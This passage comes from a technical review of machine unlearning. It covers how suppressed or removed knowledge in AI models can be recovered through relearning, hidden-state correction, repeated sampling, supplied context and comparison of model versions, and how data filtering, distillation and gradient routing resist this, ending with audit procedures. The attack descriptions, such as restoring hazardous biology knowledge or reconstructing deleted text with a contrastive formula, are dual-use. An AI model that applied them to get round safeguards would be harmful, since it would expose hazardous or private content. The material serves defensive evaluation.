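PARS did best after relearning, though a good deal still came back. Compared with SAM, it reduced the recalled wording by 35% and the recalled facts by 10%. (The paper's text gives 61% and 19%, which don't match its own table.)

This relearning run used part of the forget set, so it could teach the articles again. It evidently did, because the SimNPO model scored 78.9 afterward, while the original model scored only 56.3 before any unlearning. PARS may therefore have done well partly by making the articles harder to learn, whether or not the model still knew them.

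PARS and NPO both scored 20.4 on TOFU after relearning. PARS also left an obvious trace. A score measuring the model's familiarity with the forget set fell from −1.8 to −104.6, while the other methods' scores stayed between −3.1 and −6.3. An adversary might find the hidden texts by looking for passages to which the model assigns extremely low probability. Training with PARS took about two hours longer than with NPO and needed 15–50% more memory.

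### Rearranged or collapsed

If unlearning only rearranges the hidden states, it should be possible to put them back. Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, tried this with image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. They used existing methods to make a classifier forget three of its ten classes, then looked for a matrix M that turned the new hidden states back into the original ones. M minimises

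Σ ‖h₀(x) − M h(x)‖²

over a small set of pictures outside the forget set, where h₀(x) is the original model's state for picture x and h(x) is the unlearned model's. The calculation took about six seconds. They then passed the corrected states to the original model's last layer.

The table shows accuracy on new pictures from the forgotten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains digits from house numbers. Before the correction, most of the unlearned models scored close to zero.

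| Model | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| Existing methods, after correction | 82–95% | 91–94% |
| Reference model, after correction | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| One-point contraction, after correction | 44.2% | 50.6% |

A single matrix undid most of the forgetting, so these methods had come close to an invertible recoding, like writing every name backwards.

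The reference model was never trained on the forgotten classes, but after the same correction it still recognised 70.4% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, because what it had learned from other pictures also helped to distinguish these. Only accuracy above the reference model's counts as residual information. That excess is 11–24 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2–6 for SVHN, where most of the apparent recovery came from a general ability to tell digits apart.

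Other studies of image classifiers need the same comparison. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) found that linear probes could still classify about 70–95% of images from the forgotten classes. *FG-OrIU* (2026) attached a new last layer to models unlearned with existing methods and recovered 15–70% of the original performance. It trained the new layer on the full dataset, including the forgotten classes, so some of that performance was probably newly learned.

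A developer can pass the usual tests without changing the hidden states. Jung and colleagues recalculated only the last layer and cut accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 classes from 94.8% to 0.4%, while accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov report that some existing methods rely heavily on changes to the last layer's biases, the fixed numbers it adds to the scores. Restoring the original biases could undo such forgetting, as it did in the small network that compressed sixteen features into four numbers.

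Jung and colleagues' own method, one-point contraction, tries to make all forgotten pictures look the same to the model. It minimises

E_retain[classification error] + E_forget ‖m(x)‖,

where m(x) is the list of scores for picture x and ‖m(x)‖ is its length. At length zero, every class gets the same score and the model is completely uncertain. RMU also aims at a single point, but one far from zero.

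The paper proves that if the list of scores is short enough, the output must be uncertain. With ten classes and a list of length r, the entropy of the output in nats is greater than

ln(1 + 9e^(−1.054r)).

This rises to the maximum, ln 10, as r approaches zero. But the proof covers only the output, and very small numbers can carry as much information as large ones, since an adversary can multiply them all by a thousand.

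Experimental evidence suggests that contraction also removes information from the hidden states. When Jung and colleagues fitted a new last layer to the contracted CIFAR-10 states, it classified exactly a third of the forgotten training pictures correctly. A classifier gets that score by assigning all the pictures from the three forgotten classes to just one of those classes. The states apparently no longer distinguished the three classes from one another, but still distinguished them from the remaining classes.

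Contraction can also remove too much. In another test, Jung and colleagues had a model forget a random tenth of its house-number pictures. A reference model that had never seen those pictures recognised 92.9% of them, since they showed ordinary digits, but the contracted model recognised only 7.5%. If the contracted model misreads a clear picture of a 7, an observer has good reason to suspect that the picture was in the forget set.

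Language models can also keep most of the knowledge they are trained to withhold. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught models facts about 200 invented authors, then trained them to reply "I don't know" to questions about two of them. The hidden states changed mainly in the late layers. The researchers measured the average change in hidden states when a model unlearned different authors, then reversed that change in the model that had unlearned the original two. This restored 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5 and 90% in Gemma 2, while random changes of the same size restored much less.

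The models can't have learned anything about the two authors from the correction, because the researchers calculated it without using either author. But they tuned its strength to recover as much as possible, so the percentages are upper limits. Like the re-test that defeated LUNAR, the calculation also requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning, and an adversary who had that copy could just ask it. The result is therefore better evidence about where the knowledge was than about how easily an outsider could get it.

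An outsider may be able to recover the knowledge just by asking in another language. When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen2.5 facts in English and made it unlearn them in German, its score on English questions fell only from 93 to 76.

### Retraining on other facts

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so developers need to know whether further training brings back lost knowledge. A test of this must rule out that the new training supplied the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) designed such a test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They use a strict definition of removal, under which the mutual information between the weights and the answer must be zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had properly unlearned the date should have ended up with the same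 weights, apart from the usual randomness of training.

One test for this splits the facts to be unlearned into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group doesn't help in guessing the other, such as the dates of unrelated events. Researchers unlearn both groups, then retrain the model on one and test it on the other. If the model can again recall facts from the second group, it still contained them after unlearning.

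Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods to the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. One penalised the true answers, another was RMU, and the third trained the model on false answers. The facts to be unlearned included dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge and hazardous knowledge. They then retrained both the unlearned models and the original on 628 questions and tested them on 157 others. The unlearned models were at least 88% as accurate as the original.

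This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original scores 75% and the unlearned model 66%, the ratio is 88%, but the unlearned model has recovered 82% of the original's margin over guessing. Unlearning more aggressively didn't prevent this recovery. With one setting of RMU, the model's accuracy on knowledge it was supposed to keep dropped to 25%, but retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates.

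Deeb and Roger made up random birthdays for invented people to check that their retraining didn't teach the test answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the test group after retraining on the other birthdays, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They also checked that the test can find knowledge known to be present. They stored birthdays in the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of them and reveal others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if each fact were hidden in a different place, because recovering some facts might then not help recover the rest.

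### Text that doesn't contain the answer

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when an unlearned model is trained on text that is related to the forgotten knowledge but doesn't contain the answers, which they call benign relearning. They made a model forget the Harry Potter books and asked it which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. It answered "Emily". After further training on passages that never named Hermione Granger, it gave her name. When the unlearning had been light, such training brought back the name more than 70% of the time. More thorough unlearning made the name harder to recover.

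They also tested whether models could relearn hazardous knowledge from general public information that didn't answer the test questions. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10, and one model averaged 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning. This probably overstates how much knowledge returned. The judge scored the overall quality of an answer, and the unlearned model sometimes wrote near-gibberish, so learning to write properly again would have raised the score. With RMU, relearning restored the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

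Hu and colleagues suggest that unlearning makes each word less likely but leaves the links between words. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then made it unlearn the lists. Further training on text that included "Anthony" but not "Mark" could restore the pair. The pair returned in every test when it had appeared seven times in each list, but never when it had appeared only once.

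The form of the new training text may matter more than its subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made models forget the full names of invented authors. They then compared training on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, with training on questions about different authors' full names, worded almost the same as the forgotten questions.

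The questions about different authors restored the forgotten names much more effectively than the questions about the same authors, even though only the latter contained those names. With one unlearning method, the questions about different authors restored the names in only a few training steps, while those about the same authors restored nothing. A model is very unlikely to guess an invented name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, so the knowledge must have come from the model itself.

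Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the name. Unlearning suppressed the template more than the name. When training on similar sentences restored the template, the model produced the name again.

Some of Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In their experiment with first names, English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, while Japanese text ending in the same name did so 9% of the time, no more often than gibberish.

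Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that training on text about the same topic restores the most knowledge. Yoon and colleagues found that BLUR compared texts of different lengths, so some models trained for more steps than others. When they equalised the steps and took each model's best result, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, even meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

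This makes it harder for companies to protect models that customers can fine-tune. A company can block training data about a person the model was made to forget, but it can hardly block every question with an ordinary sentence structure. Yoon and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse were far more vulnerable than models treated with unlearning methods.

To fix this, they rephrase the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that the model can't lower its score mainly by suppressing one template. With this change, 50 steps of unlearning were enough to keep the names from returning in their test. Unlearning also did less damage to the model's knowledge of other authors, and an average score on that knowledge rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

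### Asking many times

All of these attacks require access to the model's internals or permission to train it. A user who has neither can still ask the same question repeatedly. Tests of unlearning often look only at the model's most likely answer, but a deployed model usually samples its words, so a rare answer will eventually appear. If each answer has an independent probability p of leaking the target content, the probability of at least one leak in k answers is

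1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each answer has a 1% chance of leaking dangerous content, the chance of at least one leak in 64 answers is 47%. This calculation assumes that every question carries the same risk. If the 1% is an average because one question in a hundred always produces a leak, asking the others again won't produce one.

Leak@k estimates how much a model reveals within k attempts at a question, using many sampled answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues report scores for 64 attempts at questions about the news articles. The original model scored 96.4 out of 100. SAM's single answers had reproduced none of the articles' wording, but SAM still scored 83.3. PARS scored 80.6.

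A model can get a high leak@64 score without retaining any of the knowledge. If the museum's chatbot named one of the sixteen lockers at random, it would name the right one at least once in 64 answers 98% of the time. Its answers still wouldn't reveal the right locker, because every other locker would come up about as often. To measure remaining knowledge, a tester has to compare the score with a reference model's, which Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't do.

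On TOFU, RMU scored 96.7, higher than the original model's 84.3, although it is unlikely to have added knowledge about the benchmark's fictional authors. Noisier hidden states may have made its answers more varied and so produced more lucky guesses.

A leak is also more useful to an adversary who can recognise it. A visitor can try every locker the chatbot names, so even a list with many wrong answers may be enough. Someone looking for a private fact may be unable to tell which answer is true, unless the model gives the true one more often than the others.

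### Invented facts and small models

Many of these experiments use invented facts, which researchers add to a model by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove them. The researchers then know what the model has seen, but these facts may be easier to remove than knowledge from the model's original training. Deeb and Roger found evidence of this with their random birthdays. After unlearning by two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy, compared with at least 88% for real facts. After unlearning by the third method, RMU, retraining recovered most of the birthdays.

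Real knowledge is probably harder to remove than knowledge of invented authors. A method's success on invented authors is therefore weak evidence that it can remove real hazardous knowledge, but its failure is more informative. This makes TOFU's evidence against existing methods stronger than it first appears, and the evidence for PARS weaker.

The language models in these studies had at most about nine billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models. A larger model may have learned the same fact from more sources and in more forms, which could make the fact harder to remove. It may also be better at inferring a missing fact from related ones, so a larger reference model would probably score higher too. A developer testing what a large model has kept therefore can't simply reuse a threshold from a small one.

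## Methods that aim at removal: erasure, distillation and never learning

When a developer trains a finished model to withhold something, most of the knowledge usually stays in the model. Removing it takes more drastic methods, such as deleting chosen information from the hidden states, rebuilding the weights, or keeping the model from learning the material in the first place. The most thorough of these take nearly as much compute as training the model again.

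### Erasing a concept from the hidden states

*LEACE* (2023) describes a way to delete a concept, such as a person's gender, from a model's hidden states. The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the covariance between the hidden state X and the concept Z equal to zero:

Cov(X, Z) = 0.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If Z is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, its covariance with the hidden state is zero exactly when both groups of texts have the same average hidden state.

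Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (a, b), and the concept is whether a text is about viruses. Four kinds of text are equally common.

| Text | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| About viruses | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| About viruses | (2, −3) | (0, −3) |
| About something else | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| About something else | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |

Before erasure, the averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the sign of *a* indicates the subject. LEACE sets *a* to its overall average, 0, and does not change *b*, so both averages become (0, 0).

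A linear probe gives each text the score w₁a + w₂b + c. When a is fixed at 0, the average score is c for both groups. Researchers normally train probes with a convex loss, so spreading the scores around their average can never lower the average penalty. The probe therefore does best with w₂ = 0, which gives every text the same score. *LEACE* proves this for any number of dimensions.

A nonlinear probe can instead square b, which gives 9 for the virus texts and 1 for the others, and so classify every text correctly. Even a linear score remains useful with a cut-off. The rule "b above 2 means viruses" finds one of the two virus texts and flags none of the others. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about AUC, the ranking measure that exposed the swapped pronouns in patients' notes: a linear score can rank two groups differently even if their averages are equal. Other methods,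 known as distributional erasure, aim for full independence between the hidden state and the concept, which would make their mutual information zero.

In general, LEACE replaces a state x with

x − W⁺PW(x − E[X]),

where E[X] is the average state. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that is correlated with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Of all the edits of this linear kind that meet the condition, this one changes the states least. It is also cheap, because a developer can calculate it directly from averages and covariances without training anything.

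The same mathematics can describe a replacement. In *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a concept sets the covariance to zero, while switching it reverses the covariance's sign. In the example, switching would turn a into −a. Like the swapped pronouns, this would mislead only someone who didn't know about the switch.

Later layers of a network aren't linear, so they could recover the subject from b. *LEACE* therefore also describes applying the erasure at every layer in turn. This doesn't delete anything from the weights, so if the erasure is a separate step, a user with the weights can leave it out. The developer also needs examples labelled with the concept, so the method suits a broad attribute such as gender better than thousands of separate facts about pathogens.

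### Moving the weights further

Ordinary unlearning often changes the weights so little that further training can easily reverse the change. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training pictures, which reduced their accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. When they trained the classifiers further on only the other pictures, accuracy on the forgotten ones rose to nearly 100%. A reference model that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed at 50%, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information the unlearned models still contained.

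Two properties of the weights predicted how well a model would resist this. One was the distance between the original and unlearned weights, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The other was whether the two models were linearly connected. To test that, a researcher mixes their weights in different proportions,

(1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁,

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. The models are linearly connected if every mixture performs well. Training moves weights in small steps that usually improve performance, so it can return easily to a nearby model with no bad mixtures on the way. Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to design unlearning methods that resist relearning better than earlier ones.

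Neither property proves removal. Reordering the units in a layer, along with the weights into and out of them, can change the weights a great deal, but the model still gives exactly the same answers and keeps all its knowledge. Cheng and Amiri (2026) also found, in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, that closely connected models can differ substantially in privacy tests. Their results suggest that most approximate unlearning produces a model whose internal workings differ from those of a retrained one.

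### Distillation into a fresh network

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) showed that it can also keep some of the teacher's knowledge from passing to the student.

They first tested whether making a model behave exactly like one that never learned the target content is enough to remove that content. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained two students to match the reference model's outputs in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other with random weights. Both learned to match the reference model almost perfectly.

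The researchers then trained all three models on Korean. The student that had started as the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other student learned it about as slowly as the reference model. An experiment with arithmetic, in which the forbidden skills were multiplication and division, had the same result. Before the extra training, the two students had given nearly the same outputs, so a test of their outputs alone couldn't have shown which one still had the hidden skill.

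A student with random weights starts with no knowledge of Korean, so it can learn Korean only from its teacher's outputs. By the data processing inequality, it can't gain more of the teacher's hidden knowledge than those outputs reveal, but it may gain all that they do reveal. This kind of distillation copies the teacher's whole list of probabilities instead of only its chosen word, so the student could still learn a faint trace of the target content.

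Developers don't usually have a perfect reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress the knowledge in a teacher, then distilled that teacher into a fresh student. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as the reference model. How well they resisted relearning depended on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, a teacher treated with RMU solved 62% of addition and subtraction problems and still solved 6.8% of the forbidden problems. A teacher treated with MaxEnt, which makes the model as uncertain as possible about forbidden material, solved 80% of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% of the forbidden ones, and its student resisted relearning better.

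This approach also needs far fewer labels than filtering does. The student can train on unsorted text, even forbidden passages, because it learns to copy the teacher's predictions instead of the words that come next in the text. Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, which made up less than 0.01% of the training data.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, starts the student with the weights

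(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. If α is 0.6, each old weight shrinks to 40% of its value before the noise is added. Larger values of α made relearning slower but took more compute to repair. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute. That comes on top of the compute already spent on the original model.

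UNDO's results on hazardous knowledge were less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a model with about two billion weights, at α = 0.25. The model relearned hazardous biology and computer security more slowly, but its score on a general knowledge test was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

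These experiments suggest that thorough removal after training takes a lot of computation. Knowledge is entangled across the weights, so removing one ability means rebuilding part of what supports the others. Damaging the weights makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it, so a developer still has to test whether the knowledge returns.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by deleting hazardous documents before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology. A program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small language model then read the rest and discarded those it rated hazardous. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. A stricter version skipped the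 second stage and discarded every document with two or more listed terms.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the filtered data, then tested them on a version of the WMDP hazardous biology test in which the models rated each possible answer separately. Always picking the longest option gets 46% right on the original test, so the researchers excluded questions that models could answer without knowing any biology. The models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

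They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but didn't restore any hazardous knowledge in the filtered models.

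This resistance is less impressive in absolute terms, because each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and an adversary could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be finding good training documents, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. That obstacle does little to stop someone who already has the documents.

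They also tried adding false information, hoping to make the truth harder to learn. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the hazardous biology documents, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one that changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to high-school cell biology. Training on these documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better, without giving them a coherent set of false beliefs. For keeping a model ignorant of hazardous biology, replacement did worse here than filtering alone.

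Filtering whole documents also discards harmless sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. One version keeps medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. The other replaces them with a neutral marker.

With markers, their largest model (1.8 billion weights) predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, it did no better than an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. This measure favours the method, because the filter specifically prevents training on the prediction of medical words. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. To learn medicine as well as an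 unfiltered model, the version with markers needed 13 times as much further training text as a model treated with RMU.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, but the largest model in these experiments had under seven billion weights. Rathi and Radford report that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed several companies' public statements and found that no company gave precise details of what it had filtered, how much, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies' filters work as well as the ones in these experiments.

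### Confining knowledge to weights that a developer can delete

Filtering requires a developer to find hazardous text before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a method that is less sensitive to missed documents. The developer reserves part of the network for the target content, directs what the model learns from labelled examples into that part, and deletes it after training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with a method called SGTM. When the model trains on a text labelled as forbidden, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on a text labelled as safe, those weights are switched off, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

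The researchers used this to remove biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. They compared the result with two filters, a weak one that removed articles classified as biology and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table shows how much further training each model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model.

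| Method | Training steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM resisted relearning as well as the strict filter did, while keeping more knowledge of the related subjects. Learning everything else took 5–6% more compute.

The main advantage is that once labelled examples have made the reserved weights good at biology, unlabelled biology texts mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target content. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This percentage fell as models grew, but the largest model in this test had only 64 million weights.

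*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. The researchers tested it with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch each subject on or off separately, so a single training run gives sixteen versions of the model. Filtering would require a separate run for each version.

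The researchers measured what was left as the share of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same skill at predicting text on a restricted subject. When half of the data had no labels, the figure was 60% with GRAM and 85% with filtering. Much of the skill needed to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so 60% is a better result than it sounds. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, both methods removed more, and GRAM's figures stayed close to those of filtering on fully labelled data.

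The separation isn't complete. In the main experiment, about half of the training steps on restricted text also changed the shared weights, because this helps the model learn the subject. Roland and colleagues' relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped adversary to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether later training to make the model a useful assistant would weaken the separation.

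### What filters miss and what models infer

A model can learn a surprising amount from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which was trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional French phrases. In their experiments, the best token filter had an error rate of about 11%, and small increases in that rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can make up for a poor filter by removing more text, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge too.

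Even a filter that caught every dangerous fact would miss documents that teach a dangerous skill without containing such facts. Filters detect relevant knowledge, but the developer wants to remove whatever makes the model more capable of harm. Rathi and Radford note that some influential passages could look harmless.

Suppose the museum trains a new chatbot after deleting every document that mentions the prize or locker 11. If the remaining files include repair reports for the other fifteen lockers, each noting that the locker was empty on the morning of the treasure hunt, the chatbot can infer the prize's location by elimination. Together the reports provide all 4 bits needed to identify the locker, even though no single report reveals it.

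The risk grows with a model's ability to reason. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might become less effective again in very capable models, which could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. But they also note that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length to reconstruct it, which would give a company that monitors this reasoning more chances to notice. This helps only while people use the model through the company's service.

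### Handing the missing knowledge back

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology and tested their filtered models with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The models did well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web could find such an abstract itself.

Circuit breakers largely prevented this by disrupting the model's processing of hazardous text, even when it was in the prompt. The two methods therefore work well together, because filtering protects against further training and circuit breakers make it harder to use supplied information. But every defence failed when the researchers trained the models further and then gave them the abstracts.

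How much this matters depends on what the user already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may gain little from a model that repeats it. A model could still help by explaining the paper, combining it with others or correcting the user's mistakes. Filtering removes facts much more reliably than it removes the general ability to read science, which developers want to keep.

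### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even exact retraining can expose deleted text if someone kept the old model. The new model contains nothing from the deleted documents, but comparing it with the old one can reveal what the developer deleted. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, used this comparison to reconstruct deleted text. Their adversary has both models, or has saved the old model's scores for particular prompts, and knows how each deleted passage begins.

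For each possible next token, the attack calculates

log q = log p_new + w(log p_old − log p_new),

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the two models give to the token. Setting w above 1 exaggerates whatever the old model had learned from the deleted text. The attack considers only tokens that the old model finds reasonably likely, and picks the one with the highest q.

Suppose a deleted medical record says that a patient has asthma. The old model gives "diabetes" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 35%, and the new model gives them 50% and 10%. Either model alone would predict diabetes. With w = 2, q is proportional to p_old²/p_new, which is 0.32 for diabetes and 1.23 for asthma. The attack outputs asthma because the probability of asthma fell sharply after the record was deleted.

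The researchers tested this on two small models they had fine-tuned on several collections of text. For exact unlearning, they started again from the models before fine-tuning and left out a tenth of the passages. They then gave the attack the first half of each deleted passage. The table shows how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Texts and model | New model alone | Old model alone | Both models |
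|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, an unlearning benchmark; Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE; Llama 2 | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors (TOFU); Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors (TOFU); Llama 2 | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Hazardous subjects (WMDP); Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Hazardous subjects (WMDP); Llama 2 | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The new model reveals almost nothing by itself, but publishing it makes existing copies of the old one more revealing. Someone who has the old model as auxiliary information can recover more from the two together than from the old one alone. Retraining a large model from scratch would probably change many other things and make the comparison noisier, but the basic problem would remain.

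Removal therefore protects content best if it happens before the first release. A company that runs its model as a service can withdraw the old version and stop showing users the models' scores, but no company can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### The cost to legitimate work

Roland and colleagues warn that no method may be able to separate dangerous knowledge cleanly from useful knowledge where the two overlap heavily, as in biology and computer security. The filters are also imprecise. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flags are harmless.

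Tests of general ability can miss much of this loss. Rathi and Radford's models lost only a little knowledge of biology and nothing measurable in other subjects, but they lost nearly all of their medical knowledge. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Such an answer could harm a user who believed it, so a developer also has to teach a filtered model to decline questions it can't answer. This worked well after token filtering with markers. The model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model given the same training, and it rarely refused other questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

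A company that keeps its weights private can give vetted scientists knowledge that it withholds from other users. It could switch on GRAM's virology module for a vaccine laboratory, or give a filtered model access to a restricted database. Rathi and Radford suggest training the missing material back into a copy of the model for trusted users, which should cost far less than training a new one. But the complete model, the module or the database then becomes a target for theft, and the company has to decide who deserves access. Smaller laboratories and independent security researchers may find it hard to qualify.

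Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make exceptions for legitimate users. A hospital or university could train a filtered model on virology papers to restore the knowledge it needs, but so could an adversary with the same papers. The more thoroughly the developer removes the knowledge, the more work either of them must do to restore it.

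## How to audit for leakage

An audit measures what an adversary can still learn about the target content after it has been replaced or removed. The attacks differ for documents, datasets and models, but the audit steps are the same.

### Setting up the test

The auditor first writes down the secret, its possible values, and roughly how likely each value is. The auditor needs these to work out how often a guess would be right without a leak. A secret such as a laboratory method has no natural list of values, so the auditor has to turn it into questions with known answers.

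The audit should also specify the adversary's level of access and auxiliary information. Some adversaries see a single answer, while others can request thousands, hold the model's weights or have an earlier version. The audit should assume the most access that any outsider will have. If people can only question a chatbot, the auditor samples many answers to each question. If the developer publishes the weights, the auditor also needs to use generative probes and test relearning.

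The baseline is how well the adversary does without the release. For a document or dataset, this is how well the adversary can guess from the auxiliary information alone. For a model, it is the score of a reference model.

| Decision | Redacted court file | Hospital notes with surrogates | Museum chatbot with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and candidates | The witness's surname, from a list weighted by frequency | The patient in each note, from everyone the hospital serves | The prize's locker, from sixteen |
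| Access | The PDF file | All the released notes | The weights and any earlier version |
| Auxiliary information | The court's calendar | News reports and an agent with web search | Repair reports for the lockers |
| Baseline | The likeliest surname given the calendar | The best guess without the notes | A chatbot trained without the location |
| Planted secrets | Invented names, redacted the same way | Invented patients | Invented prizes in other buildings |

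The museum has only one prize, so a single test can't distinguish a leak from a lucky guess. The auditor therefore plants more secrets, called canaries, and records their true values. For example, the museum could invent 300 prizes, draw a locker at random for each, add them to the training data and then treat them the same way as the real one. The canaries should enter at the same stage of training as the real secret and appear about as often. Facts that a developer adds just before unlearning, like Deeb and Roger's random birthdays, can be easier to remove than facts from the original training.

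Before testing the treated version, the auditor should run the attack on the untreated one. If the attack can't find the secrets there, its failure after treatment is no evidence that they are gone.

If an attack needs training, as a probe does, the auditor should train it on some secrets and test it on others. The auditor should split the secrets by person, because two questions about the same person may have overlapping answers, and should use a third group of secrets to tune any settings.

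The adversary should know everything about the treatment except secret keys and random draws. SWAP, the editor that exchanged "he" and "she", looked safest until the test included an adversary who changed the words back.

Averages can hide the people who are worst protected. Software that misses only one identifier in a thousand can still leave a real identifier in about a third of long hospital notes. An audit should therefore report results per person as well as per word, and give the worst case. The worst result among several hundred is usually due partly to chance, so the auditor should repeat the attack on the worst-affected people before reporting a figure for them.

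### When the attack finds nothing

Suppose the museum trains its chatbot on 300 invented nine-digit door codes and then treats it. The auditor asks for each code once, and the chatbot gets none right. A blind guess has a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, so the baseline is practically zero.

If each trial leaks with independent probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

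p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, at least one leak would have appeared more than 95% of the time. The true rate may be zero, but at 95% confidence the audit can't rule out 1%. A chatbot with that rate would leak about 10,000 times in a million such questions.

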